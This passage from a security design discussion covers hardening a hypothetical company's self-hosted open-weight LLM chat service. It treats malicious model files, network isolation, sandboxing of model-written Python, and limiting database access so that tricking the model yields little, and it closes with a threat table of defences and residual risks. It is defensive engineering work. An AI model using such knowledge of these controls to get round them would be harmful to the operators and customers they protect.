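The hypothetical company could first set up a temporary virtual machine for new models, with no hub token, cloud key or database login. An engineer downloads a pinned revision of the open-weight model there, keeps the safetensors files and reads the configuration and chat template. If the repository contains Python files, the engineer either reads the code before allowing it or chooses a model whose architecture the engine already supports. The company then hashes the approved files, copies them to the GPU machines and deletes the virtual machine.

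The two GPU machines go on a private network that accepts requests only from the reverse proxy. They can exchange messages with each other but can't open connections to the internet. The engine runs in a container under an ordinary user account, with read-only access to the model and a private cache directory. The proxy forwards requests only to the chat address and requires a login. Since the product is a text chat, the company turns off media, tensor inputs and adapter loading.

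The two machines still have to trust each other. If an attacker exploits an unknown flaw in the API server, they can probably attack the workers on both machines, read customers' conversations and return stolen data in replies. But they won't find a cloud key or database login there, and they can't easily download more malware.

The arithmetic feature needs a different solution because it runs Python programs that the model writes. The company could replace Python with a calculator that accepts only numbers and mathematical operations. Like safetensors for weights, this leaves no way to include code, but it limits the feature to simpler questions. If customers need full Python, each program should run in a temporary sandbox with no network connection or database login. An ordinary container isn't enough; vLLM warns that the container for its demonstration Python tool has no network isolation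 by default and might be able to reach the engine's internal ports.

The database login stays in the application, which looks up orders and gives the model only the result. The company can limit that login to reading the current customer's orders. Someone who tricks the model could then steal little from other customers.

| Attacker | Defence | Remaining risk | Cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
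| Publisher | Weights in safetensors | Other files in the repository, altered weights | Very low, unless the model needs converting | Design argument and one outside audit |
| Publisher | A loader policy for pickle files | Misuse of permitted functions | A fifth of harmless models failed to load with PickleBall | Measurement on 336 models |
| Publisher | A separate machine for new models, and no outgoing connections from the servers | Flaws in the kernel, GPU driver or virtual machine software | Manual transfer of models and updates | Design argument |
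| Publisher | Pinned versions, hashes and signatures | A harmful model from the expected publisher | Low for hashes, but signatures depend on the publisher | Design argument |
| Client | A reverse proxy, with optional inputs turned off | Unknown flaws in handling text | Fewer features and one more program to maintain | Expert advice |
| Client or publisher | Regular updates | Flaws that nobody has fixed, and formats that run code by design | Testing time and broken compatibility | Expert advice, with measurements of slow adoption |
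| Someone who reaches the internal ports | A private network and firewall | An attacker who already controls one of the machines | Network administration | Expert advice |
| Author of text | A calculator, or a sandbox without a network or credentials | Wrong answers, flaws in the sandbox | A more limited feature or slower replies | Design argument |

The company could also choose a model small enough to fit on one machine and run a separate copy on each. The machines then wouldn't need to exchange messages, and an attacker who took over one wouldn't automatically have a route to the other. Each would still need a firewall for its internal ports. The smaller model might give worse answers, and whether that is acceptable depends on what customers use the chat for.
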